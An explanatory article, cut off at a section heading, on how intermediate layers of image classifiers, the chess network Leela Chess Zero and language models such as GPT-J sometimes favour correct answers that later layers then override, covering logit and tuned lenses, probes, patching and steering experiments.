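# Why later layers sometimes overwrite correct answers that intermediate layers already computed

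## What does it mean to say that a middle layer has the answer?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of processing stages, or layers. Only the last layer's result counts as the network's answer. Researchers can, however, take the numbers that leave an earlier layer and convert those into an answer too, as if the network stopped there. Usually the early answers are poor and improve with depth. Sometimes a layer partway through favours the correct answer and the complete network then gives a wrong one. Researchers have reported such cases in image classifiers, language models, models that take both images and text, and a chess engine, and they often call the phenomenon overthinking. (The same word now also names the tendency of language models to write out far more reasoning than a problem needs, which is a different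 thing.)

If a network computes correct answers in its middle layers and then loses them, it could become more accurate without learning anything new. Whether this happens depends on what it means for a layer to "have" an answer, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how these networks work.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that lets non-experts look inside language models. GPT-2, the OpenAI model tested in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

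The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component do the computing. Attention heads, of which each layer has several, copy information from other token positions. While the model processes the last word of "The Colosseum is in", a head can fetch information from the position of "Colosseum". Heads can look back at earlier positions but never ahead. The MLP, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe MLPs as the components that often transform features and retrieve facts. With h_l for the residual stream after layer l:

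h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output of layer l + MLP output of layer l

After the last layer, L, comes the output step. An operation called LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and a matrix, W_U, converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits:

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L)

The model turns logits into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

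### Reading a layer before the last

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output step earlier. A blogger, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did so with GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens:

logits at layer l = W_U · LayerNorm(h_l)

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the final state h_L equals h_l plus the sum of the later layers' outputs. The logit-lens formula leaves that sum out, which gives the numbers the network would produce if every later layer output zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the logit lens this way, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the reading as the model's prediction at that layer "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream". A logit-lens reading is therefore the output of a shortened network that nobody trained to make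 predictions.

It is a little surprising that the readings make sense at all. The *interpreting GPT* post points out that one could build a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. All the information would survive, but the lens would return nonsense. The post gives two reasons why the lens works better on real transformers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, which tends to keep the vector in the same coordinates, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2's 48 layers, the readings tended to go from nonsense or crude guesses to a fairly good guess around the middle, which later layers refined. After the words "GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early reading completed the last word as "autoreceptor", and later layers moved to the correct "autoregressive".

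An example with numbers shows how the opposite can happen. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A, which is right, and B, which is wrong, and suppose the network has 30 layers. After layer 20 the lens gives A a logit of 4 and B a logit of 2. Softmax over the two gives A a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or 88%. Layers 21 to 30 then add −3 to A and +1 to B. The final logits are 1 and 3, and the probability of A falls to 12%. (The example leaves out LayerNorm. For any one input it acts roughly as multiplication by a common factor, which can widen or narrow the gap between two answers but cannot reverse their order.)

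The probability of A would also have fallen to 12% if the later layers had left A at 4 and raised B to 6, so researchers can't tell from the output alone whether late layers pushed the right answer down or a wrong one up. To find out, they look at what each layer added. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the final logits are a linear function of the summed layer outputs, so researchers can isolate what a single layer or head contributed. Suppose one head in layer 25 accounts for −2 of the change to A and the whole +1 to B. Without that head, the logits would be 3 and 2, and A would win with 73%. This assumes that the layers after it would still produce the same outputs, but they might not, because their input includes what the head added.

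Belrose and colleagues designed a different reading, the tuned lens, for cases where middle layers store information in another form than the output step expects. They insert a small learned correction for each layer, a matrix A_l and a vector b_l, before the usual output step:

logits at layer l = W_U · LayerNorm(A_l · h_l + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens's correction to bring its reading as close as possible to the network's own final output, without using the correct answers. When the lens shows the right answer at a middle layer and the final output is wrong, its reading therefore differs from the output it was trained to match. They also checked whether the lens picks up features that matter to the network. In Pythia 410M, a small open language model, they found the directions in the layer-18 state that most affected the lens reading, erased each one in the running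 network, and measured how much the output changed. Directions that had a larger effect on the lens reading also tended to have a larger effect on the output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Some researchers deliberately keep the plain logit lens. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains that the plain lens measures how close a state already is to one from which the answer can be read, whereas the tuned lens estimates what the state would become after further processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which replaces all the later layers with a single linear map representing their average effect over a thousand prompts. Its readings in the middle layers often name concepts the model is processing and turn into the next token only in the last few layers, so it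 is a less direct measure of which answer ranks highest at a given layer.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small, separate classifier. A researcher collects a layer's states on many labelled examples, such as pictures of three objects and pictures of four, and trains the probe to tell the labels apart. If it succeeds on new examples, the state contains information that correlates with the label. The probe does not use W_U, so it can find information in forms that the output step would miss.

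Lenses and probes only observe, so researchers combine them with methods that change the computation:

- Ablation removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what depends on it. If the output stays the same, the component may still have been at work, since Barez and colleagues note that other pathways can preserve the behaviour.
- Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one from another input. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a state from the first run, pasted into the second, changes "Rome" to "Paris", that state carried the information which separates the two answers.
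- Steering adds a chosen direction to the internal state to push the output one way. Researchers often obtain the direction by subtracting the average state on one kind of example from the average state on another. The method reliably changes whether a chat model refuses requests, for instance, though Barez and colleagues warn that successful steering does not by itself explain how the model produces the behaviour.

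### Three claims that sound alike

"The middle layer has the answer" can mean any of the following.

- The answer is the top reading: passed through the lens, the layer's state gives the correct answer the highest score.
- A probe can extract it: a classifier trained on the layer's states can recover the correct answer.
- The network uses it: changing that information in the layer changes what the network goes on to do.

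In practice, one of these claims can be true of a state while another is false. In an example from the *interpreting GPT* post, GPT-2 must repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage. The lens ranks "plasma" low at the position where the word is due until the very last layers, yet the model then produces it correctly. The information must already have been somewhere in the network, in a form or at a position where that reading did not show it. Lincroft and colleagues show something similar with the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the state at the word "Tower" gives "France" as its top reading and "Paris" only as its third. Pasted into the Colosseum prompt, the same state makes the model answer "Paris", so it had the answer judged by its effect on the output, though not by its top reading.

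A state can also hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may still find this information with high accuracy, and a clear lens reading does not prove that later layers use it either. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) calls such a reading representational rather than causal evidence, so it also intervenes on the states it measures with the lens.

Whether we can say that later layers overwrote an answer depends on which claim the evidence supports. If the lens ranks the right answer first in the middle and second at the end, the later layers' additions reversed the order, but it is an open question whether the earlier ranking meant anything. If only a probe finds the right answer, there may have been nothing to overwrite, because the information could have been in the stream without any layer turning it into a score for an answer. Evidence that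 the network used the right answer is the hardest to get, since the network ends up giving a different one. One way to look for it is to remove or alter a late component and see whether the network then gives the right answer.

The "top reading" can mean the token that scores highest in the entire vocabulary or only the one that scores highest among the candidate answers. On a yes-or-no question where "yes" is correct, a middle state could score "yes" above "no" while thousands of irrelevant tokens score higher than both. A researcher who compares only the two candidates would count that state as having the answer, but one who ranks all 50,257 tokens would not.

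### The study that named overthinking

The term comes from work on image classifiers. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) took four standard convolutional networks and attached six internal classifiers to each, at the points where the network had done roughly 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of its computation. Each internal classifier is a probe in the sense used above. It shrinks the layer's output and passes it through one layer of weights trained on the correct labels. For their main measurements, they froze the original network and trained only the internal classifiers, so the network's own answers did not change.

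Their main case is the network VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the test images. The table shows where the correct answer first appeared. All figures are shares of the whole test set.

| Correct answer first appears at | Share of images | Portion that ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal classifier 1 | 24% | 3% |
| Internal classifier 2 | 15% | 4% |
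| Internal classifier 3 | 14% | 3% |
| Internal classifier 4 | 6% | 2% |
| Internal classifier 5 | 8% | 3% |
| Internal classifier 6 | 4% | 1% |
| Final layer | 4% | none |
| Nowhere | 25% | 25% |

An override occurs when a middle layer's reading favours the correct answer but the final output favours another. In the table, overrides make up 16% of all images, or about two in five of the network's mistakes. Any-layer accuracy is the share of items that at least one layer gets right. Here it was 75%, 16 points above the final layer's accuracy. Users of the network could not have obtained that 75%, because choosing the right layer for each image requires knowing the answer beforehand. Across the four networks, Kaya and colleagues found a gap of 14 points on Tiny ImageNet, 13 on CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and 4 on the easier CIFAR-10 (10 categories).

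A late rescue is the reverse case, in which a middle layer's reading is wrong and the final output is right. In the table, the first internal classifier was right on 24% of images, the final layer was right on 59%, and both were right on 21%. Relative to the first classifier, the later layers therefore made overrides on 3% of images and late rescues on 38%. The sixth internal classifier scored 59.3% against the network's 58.6%, so overrides and late rescues relative to it were nearly equal in number. Any-layer accuracy counts the overrides from all six classifiers and subtracts no rescues, so it will always make the later layers look worse than a comparison with any single layer does.

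To explain why the answers changed, Kaya and colleagues looked at 46 images that only the first internal classifier got right. They suggest that this classifier recognised the general shape of a prominent object, while later layers picked up misleading details. In one picture, the first classifier identified a banana, but the final layer predicted "ice cream", apparently because of the fruit's exposed top. Heat maps of the influential image regions fit this explanation, but the examples were selected, and the study did not test the explanation by changing the details.

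In another experiment the cause was known, because the network had been trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On CIFAR-10 images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. The correct answer was recoverable until late in the network, where the response learned from the planted training displaced it.

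Kaya and colleagues then tried early exit, which means taking the answer from a middle layer and skipping the rest. They stopped at the first internal classifier that gave any category a probability above a set threshold, and took the most confident prediction if none did. On the network with the planted fault, this raised accuracy on the marked images from 12 to 84%. On ordinary Tiny ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 improved only from 58.6 to 60.4%, a small part of the 16 points. The internal classifiers gave the lost answers a probability of about 0.3 on average, against 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the lost answers rarely passed the threshold.

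Training the network and its internal classifiers together from scratch raised the figure to 63.4%. Little of that extra gain came from choosing when to stop, since the sixth internal classifier of the jointly trained network reached 63.1% on its own. Stopping early did more to reduce computation. On CIFAR-100, the jointly trained VGG-16 scored 72.5% with at most half the original computation, while the original network scored 70.9% when run in full.

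Kaya and colleagues used "overthinking" for every input that an internal classifier got right before the final layer, including the many where the extra layers did no harm but wasted computation. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) applied the term to language models for the harmful case, in which a network does worse at its last layer than at an earlier one. They also replaced the trained internal classifiers with the logit lens, which applies the network's own output step to intermediate layers.

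## Does a chess network find winning moves and then reject them?

Chess puzzles suit the study of overrides because each has one clearly winning move, which a program can verify. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer's reading ranked the winning move first and the final output ranked another move first. They call these forgotten puzzles, and they attribute them to a prior: a preference for answers that are usually right on the training data, whatever the case at hand. In their account, Leela's late layers favour safe moves, while the winning move in a puzzle often looks risky. (The study first appeared in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and its authors have revised it since.)

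### Reading a chess network layer by layer

Leela combines a neural network with a search program. For each position, the network produces two main outputs. The policy head gives every legal move a probability, and the value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Most of the study concerns the policy head on its own. The network processes the position once, and the move with the highest probability counts as its answer.

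The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and its attention heads can copy information between any two of them. After the last layer, the policy head turns the state of each square into two vectors, one for a piece leaving the square and one for a piece arriving there. The score of a move from square a to square b is the product of two of these vectors:

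logit(a to b) = departure(a) · arrival(b)

A softmax over the legal moves then gives their probabilities. The lens applied to Leela therefore ranks only legal moves, typically 30 to 40, and uses all 64 squares, whereas in a language model it reads one token position at a time.

The ordinary logit lens does not fit Leela, because of where the network puts its LayerNorms. In GPT-2, nothing rescales the residual stream itself until the output step. Leela rescales it twice in every layer:

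h′_l = LayerNorm(α · h_(l−1) + attention output of layer l)

h_l = LayerNorm(α · h′_l + MLP output of layer l)

Here α is a constant of about 2.34. A state taken from the first layer would normally pass through 28 more rescalings before the policy head, and the ordinary lens would skip them all. Sandmann and colleagues instead ran the complete network with the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers set to zero, keeping the learned rescaling but removing the constants that the later LayerNorms add. Keeping these constants changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly the same. They did not use a tuned lens because it is trained to agree with the final output, and they were looking for disagreement.

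To check that the readings were meaningful, the researchers turned each layer's reading into a chess player that always chose its top move, and had each pair play 400 games. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
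| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until layer 10 and then climbs steeply. The last layer alone adds about 600 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player would be expected to score about 97% of the points. Bots that played the moves read from these layers on the chess site Lichess showed a similar pattern. Overall, the late layers greatly improve the network's play, and puzzles whose correct solutions are lost in later layers are exceptions.

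The ranking of the moves also changes across layers, instead of one move steadily gaining probability. Up to about layer 12, a reading's ranking has almost no correlation with the final ranking, while the spread of the probabilities stays roughly constant. By contrast, *Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) found that the early layers of a chess-playing language model already identified moves that its final layer ranked highly.

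### One forgotten puzzle

In the main example of Sandmann and colleagues, the player to move can capture on the square f1 with the queen, giving check, and checkmate on the next move. Every other move loses, and the chess engine Stockfish rates the best of these as more than four pawns behind. The table shows the probability of five moves at selected layers.

| Move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
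|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (mates) | 0.5% | 46% | 48% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
| Queen takes on h2 | 0.5% | 24% | 31% | 23% | 3% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 37% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7% | 25% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 1% | 13% |

The mating move has the highest probability from layer 0 to layer 13. At layer 0, the squares have exchanged information only once, and the capture on h2, another queen capture with check that loses badly, also gets 24%. The early lead therefore looks like a general bias toward captures. Between layers 11 and 12, the mating capture rises from 60% to 88% while the losing capture falls from 23% to 3%, so by then the network distinguishes the two. The last two layers then shift the probability to quiet retreats that had almost none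 before.

This is the steepest reversal that Sandmann and colleagues describe, and other cases are much closer. In one, the probability of a queen sacrifice that forces mate falls from 57% at layer 13 to 35.99% in the final output, where a pawn move ranks first with 36.12%. In another, a winning rook sacrifice drops from 88% at layer 10 to 12%, behind two rook moves that keep the game roughly level. Across all the forgotten puzzles in their main collection, the median probability of the solution falls from 26% at layer 13 to 16% in the final output.

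### How common they are, and what they have in common

For the main collection, Sandmann and colleagues started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They kept those that a weaker network found hard, giving the solution a probability below 5%, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly predictable. The full network solved 23,601 of these. In another 8,648, it ranked the right first move first at some middle layer but not at the end. For these, they also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board, which means it could finish the winning line if given the first move.

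Of the 8,648 puzzles with forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning the player is at some point down in material compared with the start. The correct first move gives check in 76.9% of the puzzles and captures something in 77.9%. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead.

Part of this comes from how the collection was made, because puzzles that a weak network fails tend to involve sacrifices anyway. A fairer comparison uses a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles without the difficulty filter. The difference there is smaller but still clear, with 57% of forgotten puzzles involving a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

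In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value head gives a higher chance of winning after the solution than after the move the network chose. Those estimates come from separate runs of the network on the board after each move, which is an easier position to evaluate, so they don't show that the network recognized the better move when it chose. On the puzzle position itself, the value head puts the chance of a win at 21.6% on average in forgotten puzzles and at 63.0% in solved ones. Neither the policy nor the value estimate therefore indicates that the forgotten positions are winning.

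Sandmann and colleagues checked this agreement with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that can follow it:

V(s) = Σ_m π(m) · V(position after m)

The sum runs over all legal moves m, and π(m) is the policy's probability for each. For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's own estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the probability that the policy still gives to the solution. So the value head estimates how the game will go if the policy plays it, and its output is not independent evidence that the network recognised the win in advance.

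Much of the loss happens in the last layer. The solution ranks first in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles at layer 13 and in 63.4% after the last layer's attention step, so that step returns the solution to first place more often than it removes it. The MLP right after it then moves the solution out of first place in that 63.4% of puzzles.

The last layer also corrects many wrong answers. In the solved puzzles, layer 13 ranks the right move first only 76.7% of the time. Across both sets, the last layer drops a correct move in about 3,800 puzzles and corrects a wrong one in about 5,500. Even on these puzzles, which were chosen for their difficulty, the network would solve fewer if it stopped at layer 13.

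### Does the network look ahead?

If a middle layer ranks the winning move first because the move happens to be a capture, the network has not worked out the win and there is little to forget. The case is different if the network computes what will happen after the move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reported such look-ahead in the same network, using 22,500 hard puzzles that it solves. They concentrated on the square where the player's follow-up move will land, after the first move and the opponent's reply, and ran three kinds of test:

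- Activation patching. They changed one detail of the board so that the solution no longer worked, and copied the state of a single square from that run into the original one. Copying the follow-up square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.
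- Cutting a connection. One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the follow-up square to the square where the first move lands. Setting this one connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's 4,095 other connections all at once had much less effect.
- Probing. A simple probe predicted the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%.

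Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar but weaker traces of the player's third and fourth moves, and signs that the network considers more than one line of play. Cruz also cautions that these methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the interpretation. Jenner and colleagues had not claimed that the network searches in the full sense of comparing several lines, and their results were weaker on puzzles in which the opponent does not immediately capture the piece that just moved.

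Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on forgotten puzzles. The network does not choose the solution in these puzzles but still gives it some probability, so they measured how far each intervention reduced that probability. The effects were similar but somewhat smaller. Patching the follow-up square had a clear effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the mating example above, this cut reduced the final probability of the solution from 5.8% to 1.0%. The probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, though probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones.

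These results show that the network contains information about the winning line and that this information affects its output, but not whether the middle layer ranked the solution first because of it. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues used 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the solution still ranked first at layer 13. They cut the connection in layer 12, together with a similar one in layer 13 that partly backs it up, and read layer 13 again. The solution lost first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they instead cut the most active other connection in each head.

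That makes about 1,200 puzzles in which the solution's lead depended on the look-ahead connections, compared with about 300 for the control. Sandmann and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound, since the same information can travel by other routes. These puzzles are the study's best evidence that the network had worked something out before dropping it, but they are only a minority of the 8,648. In more than half of the forgotten puzzles, the solution had already lost first place by layer 13, and some of the early leads may never have depended on look-ahead.

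### The case for a safety prior

To find out what the late layers do instead, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of move each layer favours. They used the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016 whose programmers wrote separate formulas for features such as king safety and threats. Let Δc_m be the change in a feature c when the player makes move m. The concept preference of layer l is the average change, weighted by that layer's move probabilities:

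Δc_l = Σ_m π_l(m) · Δc_m

Suppose one move raises the safety of the player's own king by 10 hundredths of a pawn and another lowers it by 30. A layer that gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% has a preference of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A layer that gives them 95% and 5% has a preference of 8. The measure needs no probe because it depends only on which moves a layer's reading favours.

On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, the readings gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. The shift fits a safety prior. But the network's rating doubles over the same layers, and a player rated about 1100 who stops launching unsound attacks has improved. So the trend in ordinary games does not by itself show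 that caution makes the network fail puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore tried to reverse it by steering. For each feature and layer, they computed the direction in the residual stream that most increases the full network's preference for that feature, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added a multiple of this direction to the state of all 64 squares:

h′_l = h_l + α · (average length of h_l) · v

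Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength (unrelated to the α in the LayerNorm formulas). They tried strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, chose the best on a random half of the 10,000 general puzzles, and tested it on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits.

The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. On the full set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that appear in both sets. Random directions had far less effect. When Sandmann and colleagues let the procedure choose among all features, it selected a safety-related one in every split.

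### Are puzzles simply won by attacking?

In a typical puzzle, the winning move is a check, a capture or a sacrifice. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the first move is at least one of these. A layer that favours such moves will pick many correct ones without calculating why they win, and checking more layers raises the chance that at least one is right by luck. A final layer that favours these moves less will then appear to reject correct answers. On positions where the right move is a quiet defence, the same final layer could instead appear to correct the earlier layer's mistakes.

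In one of the solved puzzles, the preference for attacking moves leads to a wrong guess that the late layers correct. The solution is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate. At layers 9 and 10, the top move in the reading is a queen check, with almost 50%, though it just loses the queen. At layer 12, a rook move ranks first. The knight sacrifice takes the lead for good only at layer 13, and it ends with 88%.

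The steering result is open to the same doubt. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Given these percentages and the total of 519, the set contained about 450 forgotten puzzles and about 700 that no layer solved, so steering gained about 280 forgotten puzzles and about 240 others. No layer's reading ranked the solution first in those others, so there was no correct answer to recover. Nearly half of the gain therefore shows only that a more aggressive network does better on puzzles. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles is some evidence for recovery, but the solution may also have needed a smaller push on those puzzles.

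Sandmann and colleagues accept that puzzles are adversarial by construction, since the winning move often conflicts with cautious habits that serve the network well elsewhere. To address the suspicion that steering merely promotes checks and captures, they measured how well each Stockfish feature separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves, and compared this with how well steering on the feature works. The two have a correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related features work better than this relation predicts, especially the opponent's threats. Material separates captures almost perfectly, yet steering on it works less well.

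The other reply comes from steering the network as early as layer 2. Pushing it there towards exposing the opponent's king raised the share of solved puzzles to 92.1%, although it failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the solution's probability stayed close to its unsteered level until near the end, and about three-quarters of the gain in log-odds arose in the last layer. If steering had simply made attacking moves more probable at every layer, the solution's probability should have risen earlier. The result suggests that steering weakens something the last layer does.

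The replies make the safety account more plausible but don't settle it. The intervention is also blunt, because at α = −0.5 it adds the same vector, half as long as a typical state, to every square in every position. The reported gains are all on puzzles, so we don't know whether the steered network would win more games. It might well win fewer if it gives less weight to threats.

### What the training asked for

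A network can also give a wrong answer because its training rewarded that answer. Leela's training does not ask the policy head to solve puzzles. It asks it to predict the result of a search, which works as follows. The program starts from the current position and examines future positions one at a time. At each step it follows the move with the highest priority:

priority = Q + c · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N)

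Q is the average value so far after the move, P is the policy head's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has visited it, N_total is the number of visits to all moves, and c sets how much P counts relative to Q. A move with a low P gets few visits at first, but if the positions after it turn out well, Q rises and the search visits the move more often. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes the training target for the policy head.

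Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on every puzzle with the original training settings. On forgotten puzzles, the solution received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the network would have learned to play the winning move. So the override is an error by the standard of the network's own training.

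The same experiment indicates why training might still produce such a final layer. Sandmann and colleagues computed the training loss, which measures the distance between a policy and the search result. On forgotten puzzles, layer 13 has the lower loss, at 1.72 against 2.22 for the final layer. On solved puzzles, the final layer has the lower loss, at 0.52 against 1.03. Averaged over both sets, the loss is about 0.98 for the final layer and about 1.21 for layer 13, so the final layer does better overall even on a collection full of sacrifices. Its advantage should be greater in ordinary games, where sacrifices are rarer, and training minimises the average loss.

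When the full engine plays, its search corrects most of these errors. The table shows the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move, for different limits on how many positions it may examine. One version of the search used the normal policy, and the other used the policy read from layer 13.

| Positions examined | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
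|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With the normal policy, the engine gets nearly all of the solved puzzles right at every search budget. On forgotten puzzles, the final layer delays the solution but rarely prevents it. When the engine examines only eight positions, using the layer 13 policy instead raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by little more than one point on solved ones. This advantage would be hard to use, since nobody knows beforehand which kind of position is on the board, and engines usually examine far more than eight positions.

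### How far the finding reaches

Sandmann and colleagues looked for forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, with 10 or 15 layers and different widths, and found a gap between any-layer accuracy and the current layer's accuracy in all of them. Some gap is bound to appear, so its size matters more than its existence. They did not repeat the look-ahead and steering experiments on these networks, so the evidence for their proposed cause comes from only one network. They also do not explain how that network's layers implement the preference for safety.

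This overriding may be specific to chess, or Leela's unusual LayerNorms may contribute to it. No Leela network with the more common LayerNorm arrangement exists for comparison. Sandmann and colleagues expect similar conflicts wherever a network learns both a way of computing answers and a heuristic that is right on average. Leela's search usually corrects the error before the engine moves. The researchers argue that an override in a language model would reach the user uncorrected, because language models generally answer without such a search.

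## Why do false examples in a prompt undo a correct classification?

Researchers can produce overrides in a language model by showing it examples with wrong answers. The method builds on few-shot prompting, in which a user gives the model several solved examples of a task and then a new case. A prompt for sorting film reviews might contain ten reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and an eleventh with the label missing. The model continues the text with a label. Its weights do not change, so it can learn from the examples only while processing the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

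Halawi and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when the labels in such a prompt are false. Their clearest results come from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues used 14 datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech, sorting news by topic and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the main condition, the false labels followed a fixed swap. For example, every business story in a prompt might be labeled "Sports" and every sports story "World". With 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with 40 true ones. Its errors were not just random, because on tasks with more than two labels it chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 false examples as with none.

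The researchers then read every layer with the logit lens. They adjusted the readings because language models often favour one label whatever the input. On a task with two labels, they counted a reading as correct if the right label's probability was above its own median across the dataset. If "Positive" has a median probability of 70%, a positive review at 75% counts as correct and one at 65% does not. So a layer can score well without ranking the right label first. Without the adjustment, the early readings were noisier and sometimes close to chance, but GPT-J still did worse at its last layer than at an earlier one on most datasets.

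In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. After what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones. The split came between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. Belrose and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and saw overthinking in more models, so the pattern does not depend on the plain logit lens.

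Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of late components to zero to find out which components caused the drop in accuracy. The table shows average percent accuracy over the 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model and labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, false | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, true | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
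| GPT2-XL, false | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL, true | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, false | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, true | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helped as much as removing the whole late layers, while removing only the late MLPs had almost no effect. This makes sense if the model copies wrong labels from the examples, because only attention can move information between positions.

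The table also shows that the late layers explain only part of the loss. Removing them recovered 10 of the 28 points that GPT-J lost to false labels. A 16-point difference between true and false examples remained, so the false labels had already lowered accuracy in earlier layers or had kept the middle layers from improving. Removing the late layers helped much less in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, the effect was within the margin of error. Halawi and colleagues report that some earlier layer beat the last one in all 11 models they tested, but the best layer differed between models, and choosing it after seeing the scores will produce some gain by chance. The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. They tried 15 prompt formats with false labels on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, and accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten of them.

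### Heads that copy the wrong label

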